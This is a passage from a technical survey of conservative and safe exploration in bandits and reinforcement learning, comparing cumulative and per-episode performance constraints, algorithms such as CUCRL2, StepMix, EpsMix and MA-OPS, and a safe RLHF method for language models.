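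Conservative bandit algorithms can be far more cautious than the constraint requires. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version that checks the constraint using the true average rewards, which a real learner doesn't know. Its regret was almost the same as that of unconstrained UCB, so nearly all the extra regret came from loose estimates of the budget.

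The revised learner measures its past performance by the rewards it has received, minus a margin for luck, instead of adding up lower bounds for each action. When its preferred action fails the check, it takes the most promising action that passes, and uses the default only if none does. In tests on 70 random problems with ten actions each, these two changes cut regret by more than half, even in the problem where they helped least.

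### Why a step-by-step comparison fails

In a task with several steps, an action also affects later rewards. In the two-step example, the baseline earns 5 at the first step. A rule that lets the learner take any action whose immediate reward is at most 1 below the baseline's would forbid x, which earns 3 immediately and 11 in total, and allow y, which earns 6 immediately and 8 in total. The baseline chooses the second action, so the rule has nothing to check there, even though the baseline earns only 2 after y.

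Saving up a budget doesn't solve the problem. With α = 0.1, each step must contribute 4.5. A learner that treats steps as bandit rounds assumes that the baseline always earns its usual 5, and its accounts come out with the wrong sign:

| First action | Step 1, as counted | Step 2, as counted | Counted change in budget | True change in budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 | 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 | −1 | 11 − 9 = 2 |
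| y | 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 | 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 | 2 | 8 − 9 = −1 |

The more often this learner uses y, the more exploration it believes it can afford, while its real budget shrinks.

### Four candidate definitions

In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) looked for a version of the constraint that accounts for these later effects. They considered four definitions and rejected three.

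One way to measure a learner's total performance is to add up the gains of the policies it uses, where a policy's *gain* is the average reward per step it would earn if it ran forever. This can overstate what the learner earns, because it runs each policy for a limited time and from whatever state it happens to be in. Suppose a policy earns nothing for its first 50 steps and 6 per step from then on. If the learner runs it for 60 steps, it earns 60 in total, or 1 per step, but the policy's gain is 6. A learner that switches policies often could therefore satisfy a performance limit defined this way and still perform badly throughout.

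The next option is to compare realised rewards, which are what the learner actually received and what the baseline would have received. Garcelon and colleagues consider this desirable but impossible, since even the best policy can have bad luck. In the two-step example, the best policy uses z, and in 2% of cases it earns 0 in its first episode, when the baseline would have earned 10. An allowance for luck would have to grow in proportion to √t, and they object that this would loosen the constraint over time. The allowance does grow in absolute terms, but it shrinks as a share of the total reward.

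Realised reward is a workable standard in one special case, where the baseline gives a known, constant reward. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) constrains the reward actually received in bandits of this kind. Each baseline round adds a guaranteed amount to the budget, so if no action can give a negative reward, the learner can build up enough to cover the worst possible trial. Wu and colleagues also constrain realised reward in a version where an adversary sets the rewards of the alternatives, though their bound on the reward lost to caution is higher there.

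The third definition averages out luck. If a thousand copies of the same company ran the same learning algorithm from the start, their luck would differ, so they would go on to choose different policies. The definition requires the average total across all such runs to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's expected total. Garcelon and colleagues find this reasonable in principle, but a real learner has only one run to learn from. It could simulate the others with an estimated model of the system, but the computation would be enormous and the error in the simulated total would grow with time. Garcelon and colleagues do not discuss another weakness, that good runs in the hypothetical copies could make up for a disastrous run at the real company.

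The definition they adopt holds fixed the policies that the learner actually chose. Take the list π_1, π_2, …, π_t in the order of use, and imagine repeating exactly that list many times from the original starting state. The average total must satisfy

E[ reward over t steps, given π_1, …, π_t ] ≥ (1 − α) · E[ reward over t steps, given the baseline throughout ]

for every t. Bad luck with rewards no longer counts against the learner, but a bad choice of policy does. The learner can also check the condition with a model that it estimates from its own data. Since the choice of policies depends on chance, Garcelon and colleagues require the condition to hold with high probability.

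For a task with episodes, the definition becomes much simpler. If V_k is the value of the policy used in episode k, the constraint after every episode k is

V_1 + V_2 + … + V_k ≥ (1 − α) · k · V_b.

This is Wu and colleagues' bandit constraint applied to whole episodes instead of single actions. If episodes start in different states, each value is for that episode's starting state. In the two-step example, V_b = 10 and α = 0.1 give a tolerance of 1 per episode, so the average value so far must not fall below the floor of 9.

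### How CUCRL2 checks a policy before running it

Garcelon and colleagues' main algorithm, CUCRL2, is for tasks that never end, such as managing a warehouse. It adds a check to UCRL2, an established algorithm that keeps one policy for a stretch of steps before it reconsiders. Their paper calls these stretches episodes, but "phases" is clearer here, because the task itself has no episodes. In each phase CUCRL2 works as follows:

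1. From all the data so far, including those collected under the baseline, it estimates the mean reward and the next-state probabilities for every state and action. It keeps the whole range of models that are plausible given these data.
2. It finds the policy that would have the highest gain under the most favourable of these models. This is the policy that UCRL2 would run.
3. It evaluates the same policy under the least favourable model, which gives a pessimistic gain.
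4. It works out how long the new phase could last. UCRL2 doesn't fix this in advance, so CUCRL2 adds a rule that no phase may be more than one step longer than the previous one.
5. It adds up lower bounds on the reward of all past phases and of the proposed one. If the sum is at least (1 − α) times an upper bound on what the baseline would have earned since the start, it runs the proposed policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline.
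6. The phase ends when it reaches its maximum length, or when the learner has roughly doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state.

The bounds in step 5 must account for the state in which a phase begins. The *span* of a policy measures how much the starting state can change its total reward. Over T steps, a policy with gain g earns, on average, between T · g − span and T · g + span. CUCRL2 uses the lower bound for its own phases and the upper bound for the baseline's hypothetical run. The paper's final condition, as printed, omits the factor 1 − α for past phases. Without it, the baseline would never build up a budget. The proof includes the factor, so implementations should follow the proof.

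### Returning to the baseline

In a bandit, every default round adds the same amount to the budget. In a continuing task, the baseline starts from wherever the learner left the system, which may be a state the baseline would never have reached. It may then perform worse than usual for some time, so running it may not restore the budget right away. Garcelon and colleagues conclude that the learner should be especially cautious about leaving the baseline.

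The inventory experiment shows roughly how large this effect is. A manager decides each month how many items to order for a warehouse that holds at most six, and demand is random. The baseline restocks to four items and has a gain of 0.565 and a span of 0.651. The best possible gain is 0.603. With α = 0.1, each baseline step adds about 0.057 to the budget, but each new phase subtracts the span. The baseline must therefore run for 12 steps before a phase is guaranteed to have increased the budget.

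Twelve months is a tolerable delay for a small warehouse, but other systems recover more slowly or not at all. CUCRL2's guarantee assumes an ergodic system, in which even the worst policy eventually reaches every state, so it does not cover irreversible damage such as a stranded rover or a broken turbine.

The assumption also affects the cost. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and T now the total number of steps. Let D be the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart, using the fastest policy, and let Υ be the corresponding time for the slowest policy. Without constants and logarithms, the main terms in the bound on the number of steps spent on the baseline are

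(D + Υ) · √(SAT) / (αg_b) + S²A · (D + Υ)² / (αg_b)²,

where g_b is the baseline's gain. Each of these steps costs the difference between the best gain and g_b, so caution is cheap when the baseline is already good. Total regret still grows in proportion to √T, as it does for UCRL2 without a constraint. But Υ can be much larger than D, and Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could do without it.

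Garcelon and colleagues ran the inventory task for 70,000 steps and averaged the results over 100 runs. CUCRL2 followed the baseline at first, then mixed in exploratory phases, and eventually behaved like UCRL2. This took longer when α was smaller. In the first 15,000 steps, CUCRL2 never violated the constraint at any α they tried, while UCRL2 violated it a significant part of the time. In these runs, they re-evaluated all past policies with the latest data at the start of each phase. This gives a better estimate of the budget, but their regret proof does not cover it.

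Episodes make this easier because the system returns to a starting state, from which the baseline always performs as usual. The version for episodes, CUCB-VI, computes a lower bound on the value of its proposed policy by working backwards from the last step and subtracting a margin for uncertainty at each step. It adds this bound to the lower bounds for its earlier exploratory episodes and to V_b for each baseline episode, then compares the sum with (1 − α) · k · V_b. The number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with the total number of episodes. But this relies on a real reset. If one episode leaves wear on a machine, the next starts in a worse state, and the problem of the continuing task returns.

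### Nine good episodes and one worthless one

In the two-step example with α = 0.1, the constraint for episodes handles x and y correctly. A baseline episode adds 1 to the budget, x adds 2 and y subtracts 1. One baseline episode offsets one use of y, since 10 + 8 = 18, which is the total required for two episodes. The learner can therefore find out how bad y is without breaking the constraint, but it cannot keep using y indefinitely.

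The constraint also permits much worse episodes. Nine baseline episodes earn 90, which is exactly what the constraint requires of ten, so the tenth may earn nothing. After 900 baseline episodes, the learner could run 100 in a row that earn nothing. After 900 uses of x, it could run 200, so the limit on bad episodes loosens as the learner improves. An algorithm with low regret would rarely run so many bad episodes, because it is designed to earn as much as possible, but the constraint alone would not prevent it. The constraint also doesn't protect the equipment from z, which adds 2.76 to the budget per use on average.

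Whether this is acceptable depends on who bears the losses. Zonlex's revenue all goes to one company, and a bad hour hurts the company no more than the same loss spread over a day, as long as the total stays above what it needs. For such a system, the cumulative constraint measures what the owner cares about.

Now suppose that each episode is the treatment of a different patient. Nine patients receive the standard treatment and the tenth receives one that does nothing. The constraint allows this because the learner could have treated each of the nine slightly worse but did not. The nine got only what they would have got anyway, and none of it helps the tenth. The constraint treats this case the same as one in which all ten patients lose a tenth of the benefit of treatment, because the total loss is equal. That is reasonable if only the sum matters, but most people would think it worse for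 one patient to lose the whole benefit.

A designer could keep a separate budget for each person. This makes sense for someone who uses a service many times, because the same person gets both the good sessions and the bad ones. With α = 0.1, however, each new user would need nine ordinary sessions before having one that might be worthless. Someone who is treated only once has no earlier sessions and would need a limit on the single episode. The episode-wise constraint of Li and colleagues provides such a limit.

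### Checks at set dates

Managers don't usually check a running total after every click, but may look at it every few days. Garcelon and colleagues' bandit paper therefore studies a constraint that has to hold only every T rounds. Before each action, the learner adds to its current budget the amount it would save by playing the baseline from then until the next check. If the result is still not negative after including a pessimistic estimate of the new action, the learner may take that action.

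If the default earns 0.5 per round, α = 0.1, and the total is checked every 1,000 rounds, the learner can spend the first 100 rounds on actions that earn nothing. Playing the default for the other 900 rounds would earn 450, which is 90% of the 500 it would earn over all 1,000. The ratio is still nine default rounds to one bad round, but the bad rounds can now come first. After round 100 the total could be 0, whereas a constraint checked every round would require at least 45.

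Early exploration is valuable because the learner can use what it finds for the rest of the run. As the checks become rarer, the extra regret from the constraint falls, and with long enough gaps between checks it disappears from the bound. In Garcelon and colleagues' simulations, the gap between the constrained learner and UCB also narrowed as T grew. Wu and colleagues' worst-case lower bound on regret is the same whether the constraint applies in every round or only in the last, but this doesn't rule out a benefit from rarer checks in other cases. In their simulations, Unbalanced MOSS, which has to meet the constraint only at the end, performed very well but broke it in the early rounds.

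Garcelon and colleagues also tested their method on the Jester joke ratings. The learner had to discover a new user's taste among 40 jokes over 100,000 rounds, starting from a baseline that always told the user's tenth-favourite joke. With checks every 5% to 12% of the run, regret came close to that of an unconstrained learner. However, the running budget was negative in the early rounds, as it was for the unconstrained learner. Many real users would leave during this early period, and none would stay for all 100,000 jokes. The simulation does not model users leaving, so it probably makes infrequent checks look better than they would be in practice.

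Checking performance only on set dates also spreads losses less evenly when each round serves a different person, because people who arrive soon after a check are the most likely to get untested actions. The owner also has to announce the dates, or at least guarantee a minimum gap between them. If a check can come at any time, the learner may not have time to recover, so it has to meet the constraint in every round.

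## Holding every episode to the baseline

Li and colleagues apply the floor to each episode separately. If V_k is the value of the policy in episode k, they require that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V_k ≥ F for every episode k from 1 to K.

In the two-step example, every policy the learner runs must therefore have an expected reward of at least 9, however well earlier episodes went. Saving up a budget, as the bandit algorithms of Wu and colleagues do, no longer helps, because unused tolerance doesn't carry over to the next episode. In every episode, expected reward may fall below the baseline's by at most the same small amount, κ.

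This makes it hard to try new actions. If the learner has never used action x, its lower confidence bound for x may be 0, so it cannot show that a policy starting with x is worth 9. The learner can raise the bound only by trying x, which it isn't allowed to do until the bound is higher.

Li and colleagues solve this circular problem by randomising. If the lower bounds are 9.9 for the baseline and 0 for x, a policy that uses x with probability 1/11 and the baseline otherwise has a lower bound of 10/11 × 9.9 = 9, exactly the floor. Each trial of x improves the estimate, and if x performs well, the learner can use it more often.

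### How StepMix builds a safe policy

Their main algorithm, StepMix, is for tasks with a finite number of states and actions, known rewards between 0 and 1, and unknown transition probabilities. It needs the baseline policy and the floor F as inputs, but not V_b. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It estimates the probabilities of the next states by counting past transitions.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it computes an upper confidence bound on the value of each action. The *optimistic policy* takes the action with the highest upper bound at every step.
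3. It builds H + 1 candidate policies. Candidate h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy after that, so candidate H is the baseline and candidate 0 is the optimistic policy.
4. It computes a lower confidence bound on the value of each candidate.
5. It looks for the smallest h whose lower bound is at least F. If that is 0, it runs the optimistic policy. If no candidate qualifies, it runs the baseline, which is safe by assumption. In all other cases it mixes candidate h with candidate h − 1, which does not qualify.

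The table shows a possible situation in a three-step task with F = 9, using the larger reward scale of the two-step example.

| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | baseline | baseline | baseline | 9.7 |
| 2 | baseline | baseline | optimistic | 9.5 |
| 1 | baseline | optimistic | optimistic | 8 |
| 0 | optimistic | optimistic | optimistic | 5 |

Candidate 2 qualifies and candidate 1 does not. If L_h is the lower bound of candidate h, the weight on the riskier of the two is

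w = (L_h − F) / (L_h − L_(h−1)) = (9.5 − 9) / (9.5 − 8) = 1/3.

The mixture then has a lower bound of 2/3 × 9.5 + 1/3 × 8 = 9. The learner follows the baseline at step 1. At step 2 it follows the optimistic policy with probability 1/3 and the baseline otherwise, and at step 3 it always follows the optimistic policy.

At the start of learning, the margins are so wide that even the baseline's lower bound is below F, so StepMix runs the baseline to collect data. After that, candidates close to the baseline tend to qualify first, so experiments usually begin near the end of the episode and move towards its start. Once the optimistic policy qualifies, the constraint no longer changes what the learner does.

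StepMix mixes only neighbouring candidates because a mixture's value is not always the average of its parts' values. Suppose a two-step task gives a reward of 10 for going left twice or right twice, and nothing for going once each way. A policy that always goes left and one that always goes right both have a value of 10, but a learner that tosses a coin between them at each step goes once each way in half of its episodes and averages only 5. Neighbouring candidates differ at a single step, so mixing them takes only one coin toss per episode, and the mixture's value is exactly the weighted average of their values. Each of these values is at least as high as its lower bound, so the mixture's value is at least F.

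The lower bounds need care because the learner uses the same data to choose the optimistic policy and to evaluate it. An action may look best only because its few trials went well, and ordinary confidence margins don't account for this selection. Li and colleagues' proof therefore compares each candidate with a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the data, which follows the baseline for h steps and then the true best policy. The learner doesn't know this policy and doesn't need to, since only the proof uses it.

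### Safe before the draw or after it

Li and colleagues' second algorithm, EpsMix, doesn't use the intermediate candidates. If the optimistic policy doesn't qualify and the baseline does, EpsMix randomly picks one of the two at the start of the episode and follows it to the end. It sets the probabilities so that the weighted average of the two lower bounds equals F. Because EpsMix draws only once per episode, this average is exact however much the policies differ. EpsMix has the same regret bound as StepMix, and it satisfies the same constraint as long as the value is calculated before the draw.

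If the learner picks at random, with equal odds, between the baseline, worth 10, and action y, worth 8, the average is 9. The constraint allows this, even though half the episodes run a policy worth 8. A policy worth nothing could run in one episode out of ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under this per-episode constraint, every patient would then face the same 10% chance of a useless treatment. The cumulative constraint allows the same share of useless treatments, but the learner could give them all to patients who arrive late.

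The proof by Li and colleagues implies that StepMix and EpsMix are closer than their description suggests. They call EpsMix less conservative because the policy it draws may be worth less than F. But StepMix's two candidates differ at one step, which an episode reaches only once, so tossing the coin there has the same effect as tossing it at the start and following one candidate throughout. In the table above, a third of the episodes therefore follow candidate 1, which the learner cannot show to be worth 9. In the two-step example, where the learner controls only the first action, the two algorithms are identical. In longer episodes, StepMix changes the baseline's behaviour more gradually, although one wrong action can be enough to ruin an episode.

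So it matters whether we judge safety before or after the draw. One argument for judging it before is that value is already an average over chance events. Even the baseline produces some bad episodes, and the draw adds another source of luck that is the same for everyone. But while nobody can know in advance how a patient will respond to a treatment, the hospital does know the result of its own draw and could still act on it. Once it has drawn the unproven treatment, it can no longer claim that this patient's expected outcome is at least 9.

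The first argument seems good enough if one owner bears the losses of all episodes, because the draws average out. If each episode affects a different person, the second argument is stronger, and the guarantee of StepMix or EpsMix is weaker than "every episode" suggests.

Judging after the draw, however, could prevent the learner from ever trying x in a task where trying one action reveals nothing about another. Researchers can impose this stricter rule when actions resemble each other. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses it for single decisions, requiring the chosen action in every round to have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, so data on actions close to the baseline's also help to estimate the rewards of more distant ones.

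### What a small tolerance costs

Let Δ = V* − V_b be the gap between the baseline and the best policy. With S states and A actions, and without constants and logarithms, the regret of StepMix over K episodes is at most

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ · (1/κ² + S/κ).

The first term is the best possible rate for a learner with no constraint, and it dominates in the long run. The second does not depend on the constraint. The third is the regret added by satisfying the constraint. Li and colleagues prove that StepMix departs from the optimistic policy in at most about H³SA · (1/κ² + S/κ) episodes, and following the baseline in one of these episodes adds Δ to the regret. The number of such episodes grows with 1/κ² because the learner has to estimate values to within about κ.

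The theorem shows how the loss from caution grows, but its bound is too loose to indicate how long the cautious period lasts. In the full proof, the constant in front of 1/κ² is 4608 · e²⁶, or about 9 × 10¹⁴. For a task with 5 states, 5 actions, 3 steps and κ = 1, the bound therefore permits more than 10¹⁷ cautious episodes.

Li and colleagues call their result near-optimal on the basis of a lower bound that Yang and colleagues proved in 2022. It says that under the cumulative constraint, no algorithm can guarantee a regret of lower order than

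√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ / (κ(κ + Δ)).

This also applies to the episode-wise constraint, since a learner that reaches F in every episode also reaches it on average. According to Li and colleagues, the extra term in their bound matches the one here up to a constant. For a fixed task that is true, because the ratio does not grow with K. But dividing 1/κ² by 1/(κ(κ + Δ)) gives

1 + Δ/κ,

which depends on the tolerance. In the two-step example, Δ is 1.76, so the ratio is 2.76 when κ = 1 and 18.6 when κ = 0.1. Including the S/κ term multiplies this by a further 1 + Sκ, with rewards on the scale from 0 to 1. The match is therefore good for a generous tolerance and a baseline that is already close to the best policy. It is poor for an owner who will accept almost no loss while replacing a mediocre controller.

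Intuitively, a small κ might hurt less under the cumulative constraint. Before experimenting, the learner must accumulate a certain amount of slack, and each baseline episode adds κ. Halving κ therefore doubles the number of baseline episodes it needs, whereas StepMix needs about four times as much data.

### DOPE and OptPess-LP

Two earlier algorithms also enforce a limit in every episode, starting from a known safe baseline. Liu and colleagues published OptPess-LP in 2021, and Bura and colleagues published DOPE in 2022. Both are for constrained Markov decision processes with any kind of cost. They use linear programming to search the policies that look safe for the one with the highest estimated reward. As Li and colleagues list them, their regret bounds are

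(1/κ) · √(H⁶S³AK) for OptPess-LP and (1/κ) · √(H⁶S²AK) for DOPE.

Here κ is how far the baseline's cost is below the limit. It divides the term that grows with K, so dividing κ by ten makes the bound ten times larger, however long the learner runs. For StepMix, the term added to the bound is constant up to logarithmic factors.

Part of this advantage comes from the problem StepMix solves, in which the constraint is a minimum reward. A better policy is then also a safer one, and the constraint stops mattering once the learner is good enough. DOPE and OptPess-LP handle limits on a separate cost, which StepMix does not cover. In that case, the policy with the highest reward may use up the whole cost budget, so the learner has to keep some distance from the limit while its estimates are uncertain.

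Li and colleagues compared all four algorithms on a simulated task with 4 states, 2 actions and 3 steps, defining cost as 1 minus reward. None violated the constraint on average over 10 trials. DOPE was the first to leave the baseline, but it explored inefficiently and had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP never left the baseline, so it stayed safe without learning anything useful.

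The other experiment used 5 states, 5 actions and 3 steps, with random rewards and transition probabilities, again over 10 trials. StepMix and EpsMix both reached the best policy without falling below the floor, and EpsMix was slightly faster. BPI-UCBVI, a near-optimal algorithm with no constraint, also reached the best policy but fell below the floor in early episodes. Raising the floor slowed both safe algorithms, and a better baseline improved their performance throughout.

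These tasks are tiny, and the choice of baseline probably made them easier. The baseline picks each action with a probability that rises with the action's true value under the best policy, so it occasionally tries every action. This gives the learner data on unfamiliar actions even while it follows the baseline. An old controller that always takes the same action in a given state would not provide such data.

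### When only the logs are available

Sometimes the owner has logs of how operators ran the system but no explicit rule for a learner to follow. Li and colleagues show that StepMix and EpsMix can then use a baseline learned from the logs. They learn it with VI-LCB, a 2021 algorithm that works backwards from the last step and subtracts a margin from each action's estimated value. The margin is larger where the logs contain fewer examples, so the resulting policy tends to avoid actions the operators rarely took.

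With enough logged episodes, the learned baseline has a value at least midway between the operators' value and the floor F. If the operators achieve 10 and F is 9, the baseline achieves at least 9.5, so the guaranteed tolerance falls from 1 to 0.5. This quadruples the 1/κ² factor in the regret bound. The theorem requires a number of logged episodes proportional to H⁵SA/κ², so doubling the episode length requires 32 times as many. The theorem also assumes that the operators' own policy is above the floor.

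In the experiment, the floor was 2.2 out of a maximum of 3. One set of logs had 5,000 episodes and the other had 8,000, and both algorithms performed almost as well as with a known baseline. Li and colleagues associate the better start and faster learning in the second case with the larger number of logs. But those logs also came from a better policy, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The theorem would require at least 150,000 logged episodes here, even without a logarithmic factor and a constant that the paper leaves unspecified, though far fewer were enough in this test.

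### Finding a safer baseline first

The mixing idea also works when the constraint is on a separate cost. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, require the expected cost to stay within its limit in every episode, but allow the reward to change arbitrarily between episodes. They start from S-OPS, a 2025 algorithm that, like EpsMix, randomly picks either the baseline or the learner's policy for a whole episode.

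Suppose the cost limit is 10, the baseline costs at most 8, and the upper confidence bound on the cost of the learner's policy is 14. S-OPS then runs the baseline with probability

(14 − 10) / (14 − 8) = 2/3,

because 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 14 = 10. If the baseline cost 9.9, the probability would be 4/4.1, and the learner's policy would run in only about 2% of episodes. A baseline that barely meets the limit makes learning very slow.

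Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore first looks for a policy that stays further below the limit. Let d be the original baseline's margin below the limit, and ρ the largest margin any policy can achieve. Since ρ is unknown, the algorithm computes an optimistic estimate of it, and a pessimistic estimate of the margin of the policy it has found. The search stops when either the pessimistic estimate or d is at least half the optimistic estimate of ρ. During the search, the algorithm keeps mixing with the original baseline, so the limit holds in every episode. The policy it has found then serves as the baseline for S-OPS.

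If we keep only the dependence on K, d and ρ, the regret is of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ), compared with √K/d for S-OPS alone. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the part that grows with K is a tenth as large. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that always respects the limit can achieve a lower order of regret, apart from logarithmic factors.

The proof of the 1/(dρ) term uses two untested actions, one with margin ρ and one that breaks the limit. While the learner doesn't know which is which, it can safely give the two a combined probability of order d/ρ. Each trial yields information of order ρ², or dρ per episode on average, so it takes about 1/(dρ) episodes to tell the actions apart.

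This result also bears on the gap in StepMix's bound. If the constraint is a floor on value, the baseline's margin is κ and the largest possible margin is V* − F = κ + Δ. The term 1/(dρ) then becomes 1/(κ(κ + Δ)), the expression in the lower bound of Yang and colleagues. MA-OPS achieves this term with a limit on every episode, so the stricter constraint probably doesn't make the larger 1/κ² in StepMix's bound necessary. The comparison is imperfect because MA-OPS requires the baseline's distance from the limit in advance, while StepMix requires only F. The part of MA-OPS's regret that grows with K also still contains 1/ρ.

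### Safe exploration from human feedback

Developers train language models partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people judge the model's responses and training favours the kind they prefer. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) maximises helpfulness while keeping expected harmlessness above a fixed limit. The limit applies to every version of the model used during training, including slightly altered copies tested to find improvements.

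Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, starts from a model known to be safe and moves away from it in small steps, with no mixing. It maximises

helpfulness + η · log(margin),

where the margin is the distance between expected harmlessness and the limit. (With several limits, there is one such term for each.) The logarithm falls without bound as the margin approaches zero, so the closer the model gets to the limit, the more strongly the formula pushes it back.

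In each round, people judge whether individual responses are acceptable, which gives a cautious estimate of the margin. They then compare the current model's responses with those from copies whose parameters have moved a little in random directions. These comparisons show which changes help. The algorithm then limits the size of the update so that it uses at most half of the remaining margin.

With high probability, every randomly altered copy is safe, so the guarantee covers the particular copy drawn. A small change in the parameters can change a model's expected harmlessness only by a limited amount, so the algorithm can certify a copy as safe without running it. Responses are still random, so a model that is harmless enough on average can still give a harmful answer.

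Chen and colleagues tested ZO-LBPG on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a method that guarantees safety only on average and corrects violations after they occur. The comparison method gave 43.5% of its intermediate models a negative estimated safety margin during training. ZO-LBPG produced no such models in three runs, and none of its altered copies was unsafe either. It raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, while the comparison method reached 2.94.

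*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measured how much caution increases regret in a simpler problem, where the learner makes single choices and learns from comparisons between options. One constrained algorithm had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart, and always choosing the baseline had 3.5 times the regret of the constrained algorithm. For a second algorithm, these figures were 2.69 and 2.47. The tests for violations across different settings used averages over repeated runs, so individual runs may have fallen below the performance floor.

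The larger obstacle for ZO-LBPG is the amount of feedback it needs. In theory, the leading term in the number of human judgements required grows with the eighth power of the desired accuracy, so halving the permitted error takes about 256 times as many. In the language-model test, Chen and colleagues trained only eight parameters and simulated the judges with existing scoring models. At their settings, a full run of 300 rounds uses about 157 million simulated judgements.

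## Checking single actions against the baseline's long-run value

StepMix and EpsMix fix the policy for an episode before it starts. A learner can also check each action during the episode, as it does with a safety function. In the two-step example, comparing immediate rewards with the baseline's gives the wrong answer for both x and y. Comparing long-run values gives the right answer because the losses at single steps then add up to the loss over the whole episode.

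### Splitting an episode's loss into steps

Let V_b(s) be the baseline's value from state s, and Q_b(s, a) the value of taking action a in s and following the baseline afterwards. A learner that takes a once and then lets the baseline finish the episode loses

V_b(s) − Q_b(s, a)

compared with using the baseline from s onwards. This *per-step loss* is zero if a is what the baseline would have done, and negative if a is better.

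If the learner stays in control, every further action has its own loss. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that these losses add up. For any policy π with value V_π,

V_b − V_π = E[ sum over all steps h of ( V_b(s_h) − Q_b(s_h, a_h) ) ],

where the average is over the states and actions that occur when π runs.

To see why, replace Q_b(s_h, a_h) by its definition, the reward at step h plus the baseline's value from the next state. On average, the loss at step h is then

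V_b(s_h) − r_h − V_b(s_(h+1)).

In the sum, V_b(s_2) cancels because it is subtracted in the loss for step 1 and added in the loss for step 2. Every later value cancels in the same way. This leaves V_b(s_1) minus the rewards, which on average equals V_b − V_π.

In the two-step example, the baseline chooses the second action, so the second loss is always zero and the first accounts for the whole difference:

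| First action | Q_b | Per-step loss | Loss with gains ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| y | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| z | 11.76 | −1.76 | 0 |

### The reward deficit

Xu and colleagues replace every negative loss with zero before adding. The result is the *reward deficit*, which after t steps of an episode is

sum over steps h up to t of max{ V_b(s_h) − Q_b(s_h, a_h), 0 }.

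They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the deficit stay within an exploration budget η at every step of every episode. They call this *uniformly conservative exploration*. The budget resets each episode, so nothing carries over from one patient to the next. In the two-step example, a budget of 1 rules out y and permits everything else.

A policy that keeps its deficit within η can't have a value more than η below the baseline's, because the deficit adds up losses without subtracting gains. A policy whose deficit exceeds η can still be worth more than the baseline. Suppose a patient's first treatment step has a long-run value 3 above the baseline's, and the second has a value 2 below it. The losses are −3 and 2, so the policy is worth 1 more than the baseline, and any floor below V_b permits it. But the deficit is 2, which exceeds a budget of 1.

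The stricter rule rejects the second action even though the patient ends up better off. The first step improved the patient's condition, and the baseline would have preserved the whole gain, but the second action lost part of it. The rule makes sense in medicine because a doctor can't usually justify a poor decision today by pointing to a good one yesterday. For an advertiser who cares only about the total, it slows learning and brings no benefit.

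The deficit also depends on the actions the learner actually takes. EpsMix can run y in half of the episodes and still meet the floor of 9, but each of those episodes has a deficit of 2. Limiting the deficit therefore protects people from a bad draw as well as from a low average.

Q_b averages over the system's random responses, so action z has no deficit even in the episodes where the equipment breaks. An owner who wants to prevent breakage still needs a safety function based on damage.

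This constraint also differs from the others in that its baseline isn't fixed. After each episode, Xu and colleagues recompute the baseline from all the data so far, using lower confidence bounds, so the standard rises as the learner finds better treatments. If the data show that a new treatment works well, the learner has to use it or something only slightly worse.

### Exploring in instalments

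The true values of V_b and Q_b are unknown, so the learner keeps a conservative estimate of the deficit. At each step, it adds an upper bound on V_b(s) minus a lower bound on Q_b(s, a). With high probability, the estimate is at least as large as the true deficit.

While the tally is at most η/2, the learner follows an optimistic policy from UCBVI, a standard algorithm for learning in episodes. Once the tally exceeds η/2, the baseline chooses the actions. For example, with η = 2 and estimated losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the tally reaches 1.2 after the third action, so the baseline chooses the fourth. The second half of the budget is reserved for the action that pushes the tally above η/2, because the learner can detect this only after taking the action.

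This scheme would fail if every episode started with exploration. The learner would use up half the budget in the first few steps each time, and the baseline would handle the rest. The learner would then never try anything new in any states that occur only late in an episode. It could repeat the same mistake there forever, so its regret would grow in proportion to the number of episodes. StepMix avoids this because its experiments usually begin near the end of an episode.

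Xu and colleagues' solution is to spread one exploratory run over several episodes:

1. In the first episode, the learner explores from the start until it has used half the budget. It records the state in which the baseline takes over.
2. In the next episode, it follows the baseline until that same state comes up. Then it resumes the optimistic policy, with a fresh budget, until it has again used half.
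3. If the state doesn't come up, the learner follows the baseline to the end and tries again in the following episode.
4. When it has collected H exploratory steps, it joins them into one sequence, which the paper calls a *meta-episode*, and updates the optimistic policy.

With 20-step treatments, the learner might explore steps 1 to 6 with one patient, steps 7 to 14 with a second, and steps 15 to 20 with a third. Because the next state depends only on the current state and action, the joined sequence has the same statistical properties as a full 20-step exploratory run with one patient, so the regret analysis for UCBVI applies to it.

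Early on, the confidence margins are wide, so the tally may exceed η/2 after a single exploratory action. A meta-episode could then take at least as many episodes as it has steps. As the margins shrink, the learner can explore for more steps in each episode, until it can often explore for an entire episode.

### Two strong assumptions

Without further assumptions, any untried action might break the constraint, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They make two.

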